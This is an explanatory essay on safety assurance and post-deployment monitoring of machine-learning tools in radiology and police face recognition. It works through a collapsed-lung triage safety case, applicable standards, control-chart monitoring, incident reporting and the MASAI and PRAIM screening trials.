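AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning components, first appeared in 2021 in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues' *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. A team follows it while building the model, and each stage has a template for the matching part of the assurance argument.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it produces |
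|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its setting and the model's role | The safety requirements that fall on the model |
| 2. Requirements | The model's safety requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness, and a check that they match the original intent |
| 3. Data | The measurable limits | Data requirements; separate sets for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team made them |
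| 4. Learning | The development and internal test data | A chosen model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, the limits and the verification data | Test results, with formal proofs where these are possible |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model and descriptions of the equipment and setting | A log of assumptions, tests of the installed system and an argument for monitoring it |

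Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. They start from the number of signs per 1,000 miles that the car could miss and still match a careful driver. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the car can miss it in some of them and still stop. Allowing for speed and braking distance, they require the model to detect a sign in 95% of the frames captured within 80 metres of it.

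They also limit false detections to less than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% would mean falsely detecting a stop sign about every three seconds. The car is therefore safe only if another component waits until the sign is detected in several frames before braking, which is why AMLAS starts from the whole system.

In stage 3 the team checks that its data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It keeps the verification data away from the model's developers and includes a larger share of difficult but realistic cases than usual. The error rate on that data will probably be higher than in ordinary use, so a hospital shouldn't use that rate to predict its daily workload.

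*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system and reports that the complete process yields 34 documents and other items. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy links to that case and to examples on wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment, but to none from radiology.

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) found that makers of healthcare AI considered AMLAS useful but wanted guidance specific to their field. The NHS supplement, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, followed and was last revised in February 2023. It warns that a model can perform well overall and still be unsafe because it has seen too few examples of a rare form of a disease. It also advises makers to involve clinicians from the start and to agree with the hospital on who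 will monitor the model.

### A worked case for collapsed lungs

Suppose an emergency department takes 50,000 adult chest X-rays a year, and 1% of them, or 500, show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The hospital wants software that moves suspected cases to the front of the queue. The hazard is that a patient with a collapsed lung waits too long for treatment because the software didn't flag the X-ray.

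The hospital's doctors decide that at most 25 of the 500 patients may wait more than an hour for a radiologist to read the film. They reserve five of those 25 for computer faults, which leaves 20 for the model. From a trial run, they know that 1% of flagged films and 30% of unflagged films wait more than an hour. If the model's sensitivity is s, it has to satisfy:

500 × [0.01 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s)] ≤ 20

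This gives a sensitivity of at least 0.897, which the hospital rounds up to 90%. The radiologists also say they can read seven false alerts a day without holding up other urgent films. That is about 2,550 false alerts a year among 49,500 films without a collapse, so specificity must be at least 95%.

These limits depend on how long the hospital takes to read unflagged films. A department that took longer would need a more sensitive model, and one that already read every film within an hour would have little need for the software.

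The top claim is that, among adults X-rayed on the department's three listed machines, no more than 25 a year with a collapsed lung will wait over an hour. The table shows the supporting claims, with invented results.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs | It flagged 376 of 400 in local films (94%, with a lower confidence limit of about 91%) | Next year's patients and machines resemble those in the test |
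| The model leaves at least 95% of other films unflagged | It left 9,600 of 10,000 unflagged (96%) | The mix of other illnesses stays similar |
| Radiologists read 99% of flagged films within an hour | Queue records from the trial run | Staffing stays the same |
| Radiologists read at least 70% of unflagged films within an hour | Queue records from the trial run | Staff don't start treating unflagged films as normal |
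| Staff notice quickly if the software stops | Engineers disconnected the server and timed the response | Someone is always on duty to receive the alarm |

The 400 patients exclude anyone with a chest drain, because an earlier model for collapsed lungs performed much better on patients who had already received one. Using local films also follows the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), which advises NHS hospitals to introduce AI only after confirming its claimed accuracy. The college wants hospitals to record, before any patient is affected, how they will handle missed cases and false alarms.

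This case is weak for children, who are imaged in the same department on the same machines, because the test used only films of adults. The software should read the patient's age from the image file and mark a child's film "not analysed" instead of scoring it. That protection fails if a clerk registers an unidentified teenager with a made-up date of birth. Doctors may also be tempted to lower the age limit, because a lung can collapse without injury in a tall, thin boy of 16, but they would need new evidence to do so.

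A new X-ray machine could make the main claim false without any change to the software. If the new machine takes 40% of the films and the model finds only 80% of the collapses on them, overall sensitivity falls to 0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 80% = 88.4%, and about 22 patients a year wait too long instead of the permitted 20. The case should state that the software will not score films from an unlisted machine until the hospital has tested the software on that machine.

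A software fault is harder to notice if it triggers no alarm. If the server stops returning scores, every film stays in the ordinary queue, and the share of patients with a collapsed lung who wait over an hour rises to 30%, from about 4% with a model that only just meets its requirement. About two weeks of this in a year would use up the five such delays allowed for faults.

Engineers can detect such a failure by sending the server a known film of a collapsed lung every ten minutes. They should choose a film that scores only slightly above the threshold, because if an update accidentally raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90, a film that scored 0.99 would still trigger an alert and the fault would go unnoticed. Paterson and colleagues give another reason to test the installed system: the hospital's computer may store the model's weights less precisely than the developers' computer did.

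The assumption about staff behaviour may be the least reliable. If radiologists came to treat unflagged films as normal and 60% of those films waited over an hour, about 35 patients would wait too long with a model of 90% sensitivity, and further testing of the model would not reveal this.

### What changes for a police watchlist

A police force could use the same method for live face recognition, but false matches put passers-by most at risk, and they had no part in buying the system. A force that sets its own limits can put finding suspects ahead of protecting passers-by. British police chiefs did this when they restored a biased threshold because forces were losing leads. The assurance case's top claim should therefore concern wrongful stops, and someone outside the force should set the limit.

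Suppose that limit is one wrongful stop per 500,000 passers-by in every ethnic group. If officers reject half of all false alerts, the software can produce at most one false alert per 250,000 passers-by. By the rule of three, the police would need about 750,000 passers-by from each group without a single false alert to support a claim that the software meets this limit. No trial with volunteers could supply that many people, and stored photographs are usually clearer than street images. The police could therefore justify only a weaker claim before deployment.

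The case also needs a threat model, because some people on the watchlist will try to avoid recognition. Even test results from volunteers who hide their faces will go out of date as wanted people learn what works. The hospital's test results on lung scans don't go out of date for this reason. A further claim should cover who can add or delete watchlist entries and how the force would discover an unauthorised change.

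ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is meant to cover passers-by, but its wording may exclude some of them. It defines "affected entities" as those "not directly affected by AI systems or decisions" based on their output. A woman whom police stop after a false match is directly affected, so the definition, read literally, excludes her, and she isn't an "end-user" either. This is probably a drafting error, but it means the standard's advice to help people after a security incident may not cover her.

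### Which standard answers which question

Technical standards can help a team produce the evidence for an assurance case. Each covers only part of the problem, and none of the standards below sets a minimum accuracy for a model that reads scans or matches faces.

| Question | Standard | Edition | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could hurt someone, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | ISO 14971 | 2019 | A required process; the maker sets the limits |
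| How does that process apply to machine learning? | AAMI TIR34971 and ISO/TS 24971-2 | 2023 and 2026 | Advice |
| Did the team develop and maintain the software carefully? | IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | A required process |
| Is the data good enough? | ISO/IEC 5259 | Five parts, 2024 to 2025 | Measures and a management process |
| How well does the network withstand altered images? | ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 2, 2023 | Methods for proving robustness |
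| How often does a biometric system make mistakes? | ISO/IEC 19795 | Part 1, 2021 | Rules for testing and reporting |
| Can someone fool it with a mask or a photograph? | ISO/IEC 30107 | Part 3, 2023 | Rules for testing and reporting |
| Does the organisation manage its AI systematically? | ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | A required management process |
| Is the AI system protected against attack? | ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Security duties without numerical limits |

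ISO 14971 is the main risk management standard for medical devices, and ISO confirmed the 2019 edition in March 2025. The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its official 2019 summary. A manufacturer can therefore choose a lenient limit and still follow the standard, although a regulator may reject the result.

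AAMI TIR34971, from a US standards body for medical technology, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to AI. ISO (2026) drew on it for a newer guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, whose final draft advises makers to set a model's acceptance criteria before any testing. ISO published the guide in June 2026. It does not cover large language models or generative AI, so makers of tools that use these models to draft X-ray reports have to find advice on them elsewhere.

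IEC 62304 is most useful for problems like the silent server fault, since it covers how a team designs, tests and maintains software. It doesn't cover validation or final release of the device, according to the IEC, so following it doesn't show that a model can find collapsed lungs. The standard was first published in 2006. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reported in July 2026 that the committee revising it had received nearly 1,500 comments on its draft and might not publish the new edition until 2029. IEC 81001-5-1 covers security during the same development work.

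Data quality and robustness standards also let the maker choose the important numbers. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 defines measures of data quality, while part 3 sets requirements for managing it but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". A team could use the measures to report how many test films came from each machine, but it would have to decide for itself how many were enough. Lyder, writing in a trade magazine, notes that part 2 isn't specific to medical devices.

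Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 explains how to choose and apply formal methods for neural networks. These methods cover only small changes to an image. A third part on statistical methods could be more useful for blur and poor exposure, but it appears to still be a draft.

The biometric standards make test results easier to compare. ISO/IEC 19795 defines how to measure false matches and missed matches, and ISO/IEC 30107 defines how to test a system against deliberate deception, with separate measures for people who impersonate someone else and people who conceal their identity. A police force should ask for the concealment result, because people on a watchlist want to avoid being recognised.

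An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation's management system, so a supplier can hold one and still sell a face search algorithm with a high error rate.

ETSI's standard has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It requires developers and operators to build systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but doesn't specify how strong an attack the systems must withstand. Operators must test a system before deployment, but the standard only recommends using independent security testers. Developers must publish digital fingerprints of the model components they supply.

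There is good reason to avoid universal pass marks, because the accuracy a model needs can depend on local conditions. The 90% requirement in the pneumothorax example came from one hospital's queue, and a standards committee could not have calculated it for every hospital. A committee could still set a minimum accuracy for each task, below which no local circumstances would justify using the model. The missing European harmonised standards may eventually set such minimums. For now, they have to come from regulators, laws such as Virginia's, or the buyer's contract.

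### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases in 2011 because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe. The AMLAS templates are open to the same objection because they have places for supporting evidence, assumptions and justifications, but none for evidence against the claim.

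The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. He criticised its production as a paperwork exercise and found that many of those involved had assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

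One proposed remedy is to list the reasons for doubting each claim and then look for evidence that removes them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed a version of this, called eliminative argumentation, at Carnegie Mellon University. Counting the doubts removed can mislead, since nine trivial doubts may matter less than one serious one.

The pneumothorax case shows what such a list could add. Suppose the 400 collapsed lungs in the test were those that radiologists had originally reported, and that radiologists miss 10% of collapses. About 44 more would then be among the films labelled healthy. If the model flagged half of those, its true sensitivity would be 398 ÷ 444, or 89.6%, which is below the requirement. Later CT scans of the same patients could show whether radiologists had missed these collapses.

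Independent challenge is the other common remedy, and AMLAS applies it in part by keeping verification separate from development. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer needs the time and expertise to find faults, and should not depend on the maker for future work.

There is little evidence on how well these remedies work. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" for AMLAS, which means that teams have managed to use it but doesn't show that their systems harm fewer people. When it was applied to software for diagnosing prostate cancer, a new hazard emerged during deployment. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This prompted a review of the original hazard analysis, so the assurance case was useful as a document that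 people kept revising, but it was incomplete when the software went into use.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of assurance cases with and without explicit doubts or independent review. To do so, researchers could plant known flaws in copies of a real case, such as the labelling error above, and count how many each group of reviewers found.

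## Monitoring after deployment

An assurance case rests on assumptions about machines, patients and staff, any of which can change after the software is deployed. Monitoring lets a hospital or police force detect these changes. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology is mostly manual and improvised, and often starts only after someone has noticed a problem.

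### Tests before the first patient

Acceptance testing checks a newly installed system before it affects anyone. Hospitals already do this for scanners, and Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, want them to do the same for AI. The maker should supply a reference set of images, the expected results and how far local results may differ. If the hospital's results differ by more than that, something is probably wrong with the installation. Matching results show only that the software runs as it did for the maker. The hospital also needs a set of local images, with enough cases from each group of patients, to learn whether the model suits its own patients and scanners. It should keep both sets and run them again after every update.

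The next step is silent running (shadow deployment), in which staff don't see the software's results. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, includes an example protocol for auditing collapsed-lung software this way. The hospital compares the software's results with the radiologists' reports, and experts settle the disagreements. The "enhanced detection rate" is the number of collapses that only the software found divided by the number of confirmed collapses. If experts confirm 100 collapses and the software flagged five that the reports had missed, the rate is 5%.

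The protocol counts a result as correct when the software and the report agree, so if both miss a collapse, the film is counted as normal. Experts would have to re-read a random sample of the films that both labelled normal to find such cases.

Once radiologists can see the software's results, their reports are no longer independent of it, so automation bias can make the software look more accurate in the audit than it is. Having radiologists read some films before they see the results would guard against this.

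### What staff can watch

A hospital often doesn't learn the true diagnosis for weeks or years, so it has to combine slow checks that use the diagnosis with quick ones that don't.

| What staff watch | Needs the true diagnosis? | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scans processed | No | A broken connection | Wrong results |
| Scanner settings, image statistics, patients' ages | No | A new machine or type of patient | A change in what doctors count as disease |
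| Share of scans flagged | No | A changed threshold or changed images | Errors that cancel out |
| Agreement with radiologists | Uses their reports instead | Mistakes that radiologists notice | Mistakes that both make |
| Biopsies, later scans and patients' outcomes | Yes | Missed disease | Recent failures |

Even a check as simple as counting the sets of images an algorithm processes each week can reveal faults that no test of the model would. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 radiology algorithms of its own, which together process more than 10,000 sets of images a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the weekly count for two of them fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the computer network no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer systems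 caused the drop.

Checking a model's output against the true diagnosis works best when that diagnosis arrives soon. A radiologist usually confirms a collapsed lung within hours, but a missed breast cancer may not be found until the woman's next screening. For this reason, *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* describes ordinary control charts as unsuitable and instead compares the distribution of the model's scores with a reference distribution.

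Some predictions are never checked, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whom both the model and the radiologist consider healthy. Treatment can also make it hard to tell whether a prediction was correct. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) includes this among the challenges of monitoring and gives the example of software that predicts dangerous falls in blood pressure. If a doctor responds to a correct alert and prevents the fall, the alert looks like a false alarm.

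### A control chart for 500 scans a week

Suppose triage software normally flags 8% of 500 scans a week, or 40 scans. The number varies by chance even when nothing has changed. If the scans are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly share is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) = 0.012

If software normally flags 8% of 500 scans a week, the standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points, or about six scans. A control chart plots the percentage flagged each week and usually sets limits three standard deviations either side of normal, here 4.4% and 11.6%. Staff should investigate if the software flags 59 scans or more, or 21 or fewer. Chance alone would cause such a week about once in eight years. Limits of two standard deviations would catch changes sooner but cause about two false alarms a year.

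If the true rate rose to 12%, the chart would usually raise an alarm within two weeks. A rise to 10% would take about ten weeks on average, because the weekly count would cross the limit only one week in ten. A cumulative sum chart is better at detecting small changes. Each week, staff add the number of flagged scans minus 45 to a running total, which they reset to zero if it turns negative. If they investigate when the total exceeds 20, they will detect the rise to 10% in about five weeks on average, with no more false alarms than the first chart.

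The same arithmetic applies to the size of an audit. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests, as an example, a closer review if disagreement between the software and radiologists rises from 3% to 8%. In an audit of 100 cases, that is a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be due to chance. In an audit of 500, it is a rise from 15 to 40, which is almost certainly not due to chance.

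In one of the college's case studies, an AI tool's recall rate tripled after a routine software upgrade to a mammography system, and the tool flagged nearly half of all examinations. A control chart would catch such a failure in the first week. The upgrade had changed the images' contrast and processing. Setting a new threshold for the upgraded system returned the recall rate to the expected level.

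### Failures the chart would miss

Suppose ten of the 500 scans show a collapsed lung, and the software normally flags 40 scans, nine of them correctly and 31 as false alerts. If it starts to find only five of the ten and raises 35 false alerts, it still flags 40 scans and the chart shows no change. Even with no extra false alerts, it would flag 36, well within the limits.

A fault on one scanner can also be hard to see in the weekly total. If a machine takes 50 of the 500 scans and the model stops flagging any of them, the number of flagged scans again falls only to 36. A separate chart for each machine would help. This machine would normally have four flagged scans a week, and would have none by chance in about one week in 65. Two such weeks in a row should prompt an investigation.

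In another of the college's case studies, after an update to software that measures lung nodules, the old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. The share of scans with a nodule might barely have changed, but the department found the problem by comparing scans that both versions had analysed. Any hospital could make that comparison before it switches versions.

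A scan can be delayed even when the software works as specified. In a hypothetical example from the college, a child with a brain bleed has a CT scan at a hospital whose triage software is not approved for children. The software doesn't prioritise the scan. The radiographer sees the abnormality but assumes the software will flag it, so the report comes several hours late. The hospital responds by sending every child's head scan to the top of the queue. Asking staff what they thought the software did might have prevented the delay, but charting its output would not have. Such misunderstandings are likely, since a study cited by the college found that, for 41% of devices, it was unclear whether they were suitable for children.

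### Watching the images for change

More elaborate methods look for distribution shift in the images themselves. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three such methods on a dataset of 130,486 retinal images. The best method trains a second network to tell older images from recent ones. If that network does better than chance on images it has not seen, the images have changed.

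With 500 images to train the second network and 500 to test it, this method always detected a shift in image quality or in whether patients had other conditions. Even with 30,000 training images, it detected a shift in the ratio of male to female patients only 79% of the time. A hospital that does 500 scans a week would need two weeks to collect 1,000 images and more than a year to collect 30,000.

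After an alarm, a hospital still has to find out what has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method that distinguishes a change in disease prevalence from a change in the images, and reports that it worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. This helps because a hospital can correct the model's scores for a change in prevalence, whereas a change in the images may mean that the model no longer works on a new scanner.

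An alarm does not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (October 2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues applied 30 simulated changes, such as blur and altered brightness, to images for two chest X-ray models. A monitor that tracked the numbers inside each network raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, compared with 52% for a monitor that tracked the outputs. The researchers then altered the internal numbers in six ways that could not affect any answer. The internal monitor raised an alarm every time, while the output monitor never did.

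The output monitor isn't always the better choice. A shift in the average predicted probability best indicated how much less accurate the probabilities had become, but a measure based on the model's internal numbers best indicated whether it had become worse at ranking ill patients above healthy ones. Both models fell short of the study's minimum standard of accuracy, so the exact figures may not apply to better products. Badea and colleagues report that Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, also found that such signals can move differently from overall accuracy. A hospital should therefore respond to an alarm by having experts label some recent scans before deciding whether to switch the software off.

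Another approach checks each scan instead of looking for trends. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a group of models that examine the same scan as a commercial brain-bleed detector and estimate how much to trust its answer. This approach needs neither the true diagnosis nor access to the detector's workings, but models trained on similar images may all make the same mistake.

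### What incident reports record

Regulators rely heavily on reports of individual incidents. US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports. They linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them. (The text says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but in the paper's own table the top four product categories account for 82%.)

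The reports contain little that would help explain a failure. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither gave any reason to think the device was responsible. In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), 148 of 429 reports had too little information to tell whether AI had contributed.

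The database records few wrong outputs because a single wrong output often doesn't count as a malfunction. If a model gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it may be working properly, since one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that the fault appears only across many patients, for example if the model gives 100 people an 80% chance and only 30 are ill. No doctor treating one of those patients would see anything to report. A radiologist who corrects a missed nodule may also regard the correction as part of the job.

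*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of reports. Of 903 AI devices, 826 had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in 18 European countries. Only 26 had recorded problems with their output. Makers had recalled 43 devices, but 22 of these had neither a report nor a notice. The recalls show that a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, although some devices without reports may be safe or little used.

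In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports, which it planned to extend to medical devices in May, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. This should make reports easier to search, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that it doesn't change what makers must submit. A more promising step is an FDA contract with ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November without giving a timetable.

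### Face searches that leave no complaint

Police using live face recognition quickly learn whether some alerts were correct, because officers speak to most of the people they stop. The Metropolitan Police's rate in 2026 was about one false alert per 270,000 faces. At that rate, a force scanning 50,000 faces a day would get three false alerts by chance on about one day in 1,000, so a force that saw this should stop using the system and investigate. To learn how often the system misses suspects, the force would also need to put volunteers on the watchlist and regularly send them past the cameras.

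Face searches after the event are much harder to monitor. If a detective investigates a woman because of a false match and then rules her out, she may never learn that a face search was the reason. Someone who is arrested may not find out either if the detective leaves the search out of the warrant application, as allegedly happened in Kentucky. A patient whose scan was misread will often get another scan or become more ill, which can reveal the error, but nothing similar reveals a false match.

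There appears to be no public database of wrong face matches comparable to MAUDE. The known cases come mainly from lawsuits and journalists, so their number is a minimum. Police forces could record the outcome of every search, tell people they arrest when a face search was used, and regularly run searches for which they already know the correct answer.

### Rare failures and late discoveries

If a fault affects one scan in 10,000, a hospital that processes 500 scans a week will encounter the fault about once every 20 weeks. Staff would need more than a year to see three cases, and they would have to recognise each one and connect them. Fifty hospitals of that size using the same product would together see two or three cases a week, which is a good reason to share reports. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry that hospitals can use to find others with the same tool.

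Monitoring becomes harder if software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, because there is no second reading to compare with the software's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays. By the rule of three, they would have to read about 3,000 without finding missed disease to show that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000. At 20 a week, that would take nearly three years.

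Even a common failure harms people before anyone detects it. Suppose a hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a week and the software's sensitivity falls from 94% to 84%. A quarterly audit would show about 21 misses instead of eight, which is a clear signal, but by then the software would have missed 13 more patients than usual.

The hospital can limit further harm if it has already decided who may switch the software off, as Schabacker urges buyers to do before they introduce a tool. It can also re-read old scans, which may help a patient with a slow-growing nodule but comes too late for one whose collapsed lung needed treatment that day.

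## Trials before deployment, and the case for and against waiting

Monitoring finds faults only after they have started to affect people. A prospective trial can find them earlier, by using the system on a limited number of people and following what happens to them. It tests the model, the staff and how they work together, whereas a test on stored images usually measures only the model.

Tests on stored images also can't always show whether the software was right. If it marks a spot on an old mammogram that two radiologists called normal, and nobody took a biopsy at the time, the mark could be a false alarm or a cancer that both radiologists missed. In a prospective study, a radiologist can follow up on the mark to find out which it is.

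### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for any imaging AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas, as Lund University explains.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting these cancers shows how many the whole screening process missed.

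| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. Roughly 82 women had interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, which made the rate 12% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

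The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to overrate, because most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a fall in interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it would have risen to 6.4 ÷ 8.16, or 78%, even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. They fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, while screening found 1.4 more. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

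The panel thinks finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The reduction in work is clearer, since radiologists did 44% less reading. A country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, could not expect the same reduction.

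### Breast screening in Germany

PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had at least one reader who used the AI (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

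The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists when they judged a mammogram to be normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was almost the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

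The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. Some read the films tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the difficult ones, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, so the finding that AI caused no extra recalls depends on the statistical model.

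The researchers tested their method on a comparison where the true effect should have been zero, and got an estimate of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to +11.6%. They take this as a sign that no bias remained, but with an interval that wide, the test could have missed a bias of several points. The 18% rise in detection is probably real, since MASAI found something similar, but its exact size is uncertain.

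More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may never become dangerous. The detection rate for these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not statistically significant. When the paper appeared, the researchers had no figures on interval cancers and expected to need two to three years of follow-up to collect them.

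### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows what a test on stored images can miss. Thailand had strong reasons to want the system. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them practising in Bangkok, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Algorithms of this kind had already achieved sensitivity and specificity above 90% on stored photographs.

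Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The developers had trained the model on high-quality images, and it rejected many of the poorer photographs the nurses took. Slow internet connections also delayed results. Rejecting a poor photograph is cautious, but the patient then needs to see a specialist, who may be 100 km away.

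*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that the developers should have studied how the clinics worked before deployment, because nurses and patients could have warned them. This would not have required a randomised trial, since a few weeks of taking photographs in ordinary clinic rooms and sending them over the clinics' own connections would probably have exposed both problems.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports that, since the early trouble, Google's system has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, including some in remote areas without an eye specialist. Its developers had included images from Indian hospitals in the training data. Screening on this scale shows that such a system can run outside a well-equipped hospital, but the number screened does not measure how much disease the system missed. The evaluation also warns that changes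 in cameras, procedures or patients can alter the system's performance.

### What a police trial would have to compare

The British police results described earlier are not comparable to MASAI. The Metropolitan Police count alerts and arrests, and the National Physical Laboratory measured how well software recognised volunteers. Neither shows how many crimes the police would have solved without the cameras, since officers might soon have found some of the wanted people anyway.

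A police force could test live face recognition by using it on randomly chosen days. On the other days, the same number of officers would look for the same people without it. Researchers would compare the crimes solved, the hours spent and the people wrongly stopped on both kinds of day. Wrongful stops on the days without face recognition matter too, because officers also misidentify people from descriptions.

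At the London rate of one confirmed false alert in about 17 deployments, 300 days with cameras would produce around 17 false alerts. That might be enough for a rough overall comparison, but it is far too few to tell whether the errors affected one ethnic group more than others. Searches of a photograph database would be even harder to test, because the force would have to follow every search until it knew whether the match was right.

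### The case for waiting

A faulty model repeats its error at every site that uses it, and the errors are often hard to see. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) notes that radiology AI may fail silently, by missing a finding or placing a scan too low in the queue. It also considers monitoring of these products underdeveloped. If it is right, a regulator that relaxes review before sale weakens the only independent check that works reasonably well.

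Withdrawing a tool also becomes harder once a hospital has organised its work around it. Suppose a screening programme cuts its reading workload by 44%, as in Sweden, and lets its staff shrink to match. Going back to the old method would require the remaining radiologists to read almost 80% more, so managers would have a strong motive to doubt the first signs that the tool was performing badly.

Evidence is also easier to collect before a tool becomes normal practice. Once every clinic uses it, researchers have no comparison group, and doctors may think it unethical to create one.

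It is reasonable to expect stronger evidence from those who impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. In PRAIM, an ethics committee waived the need for consent, although the sites told women that they used AI. Patients can at least ask questions or go elsewhere, but someone walking past a police camera usually has no practical way to refuse.

### The case for earlier use

Waiting also harms people, though they are harder to identify. A hospital that rejects a model because it makes mistakes may be keeping a system that makes more. In MASAI, two radiologists working in the usual way had a sensitivity of 74%, so they missed about one cancer in four.

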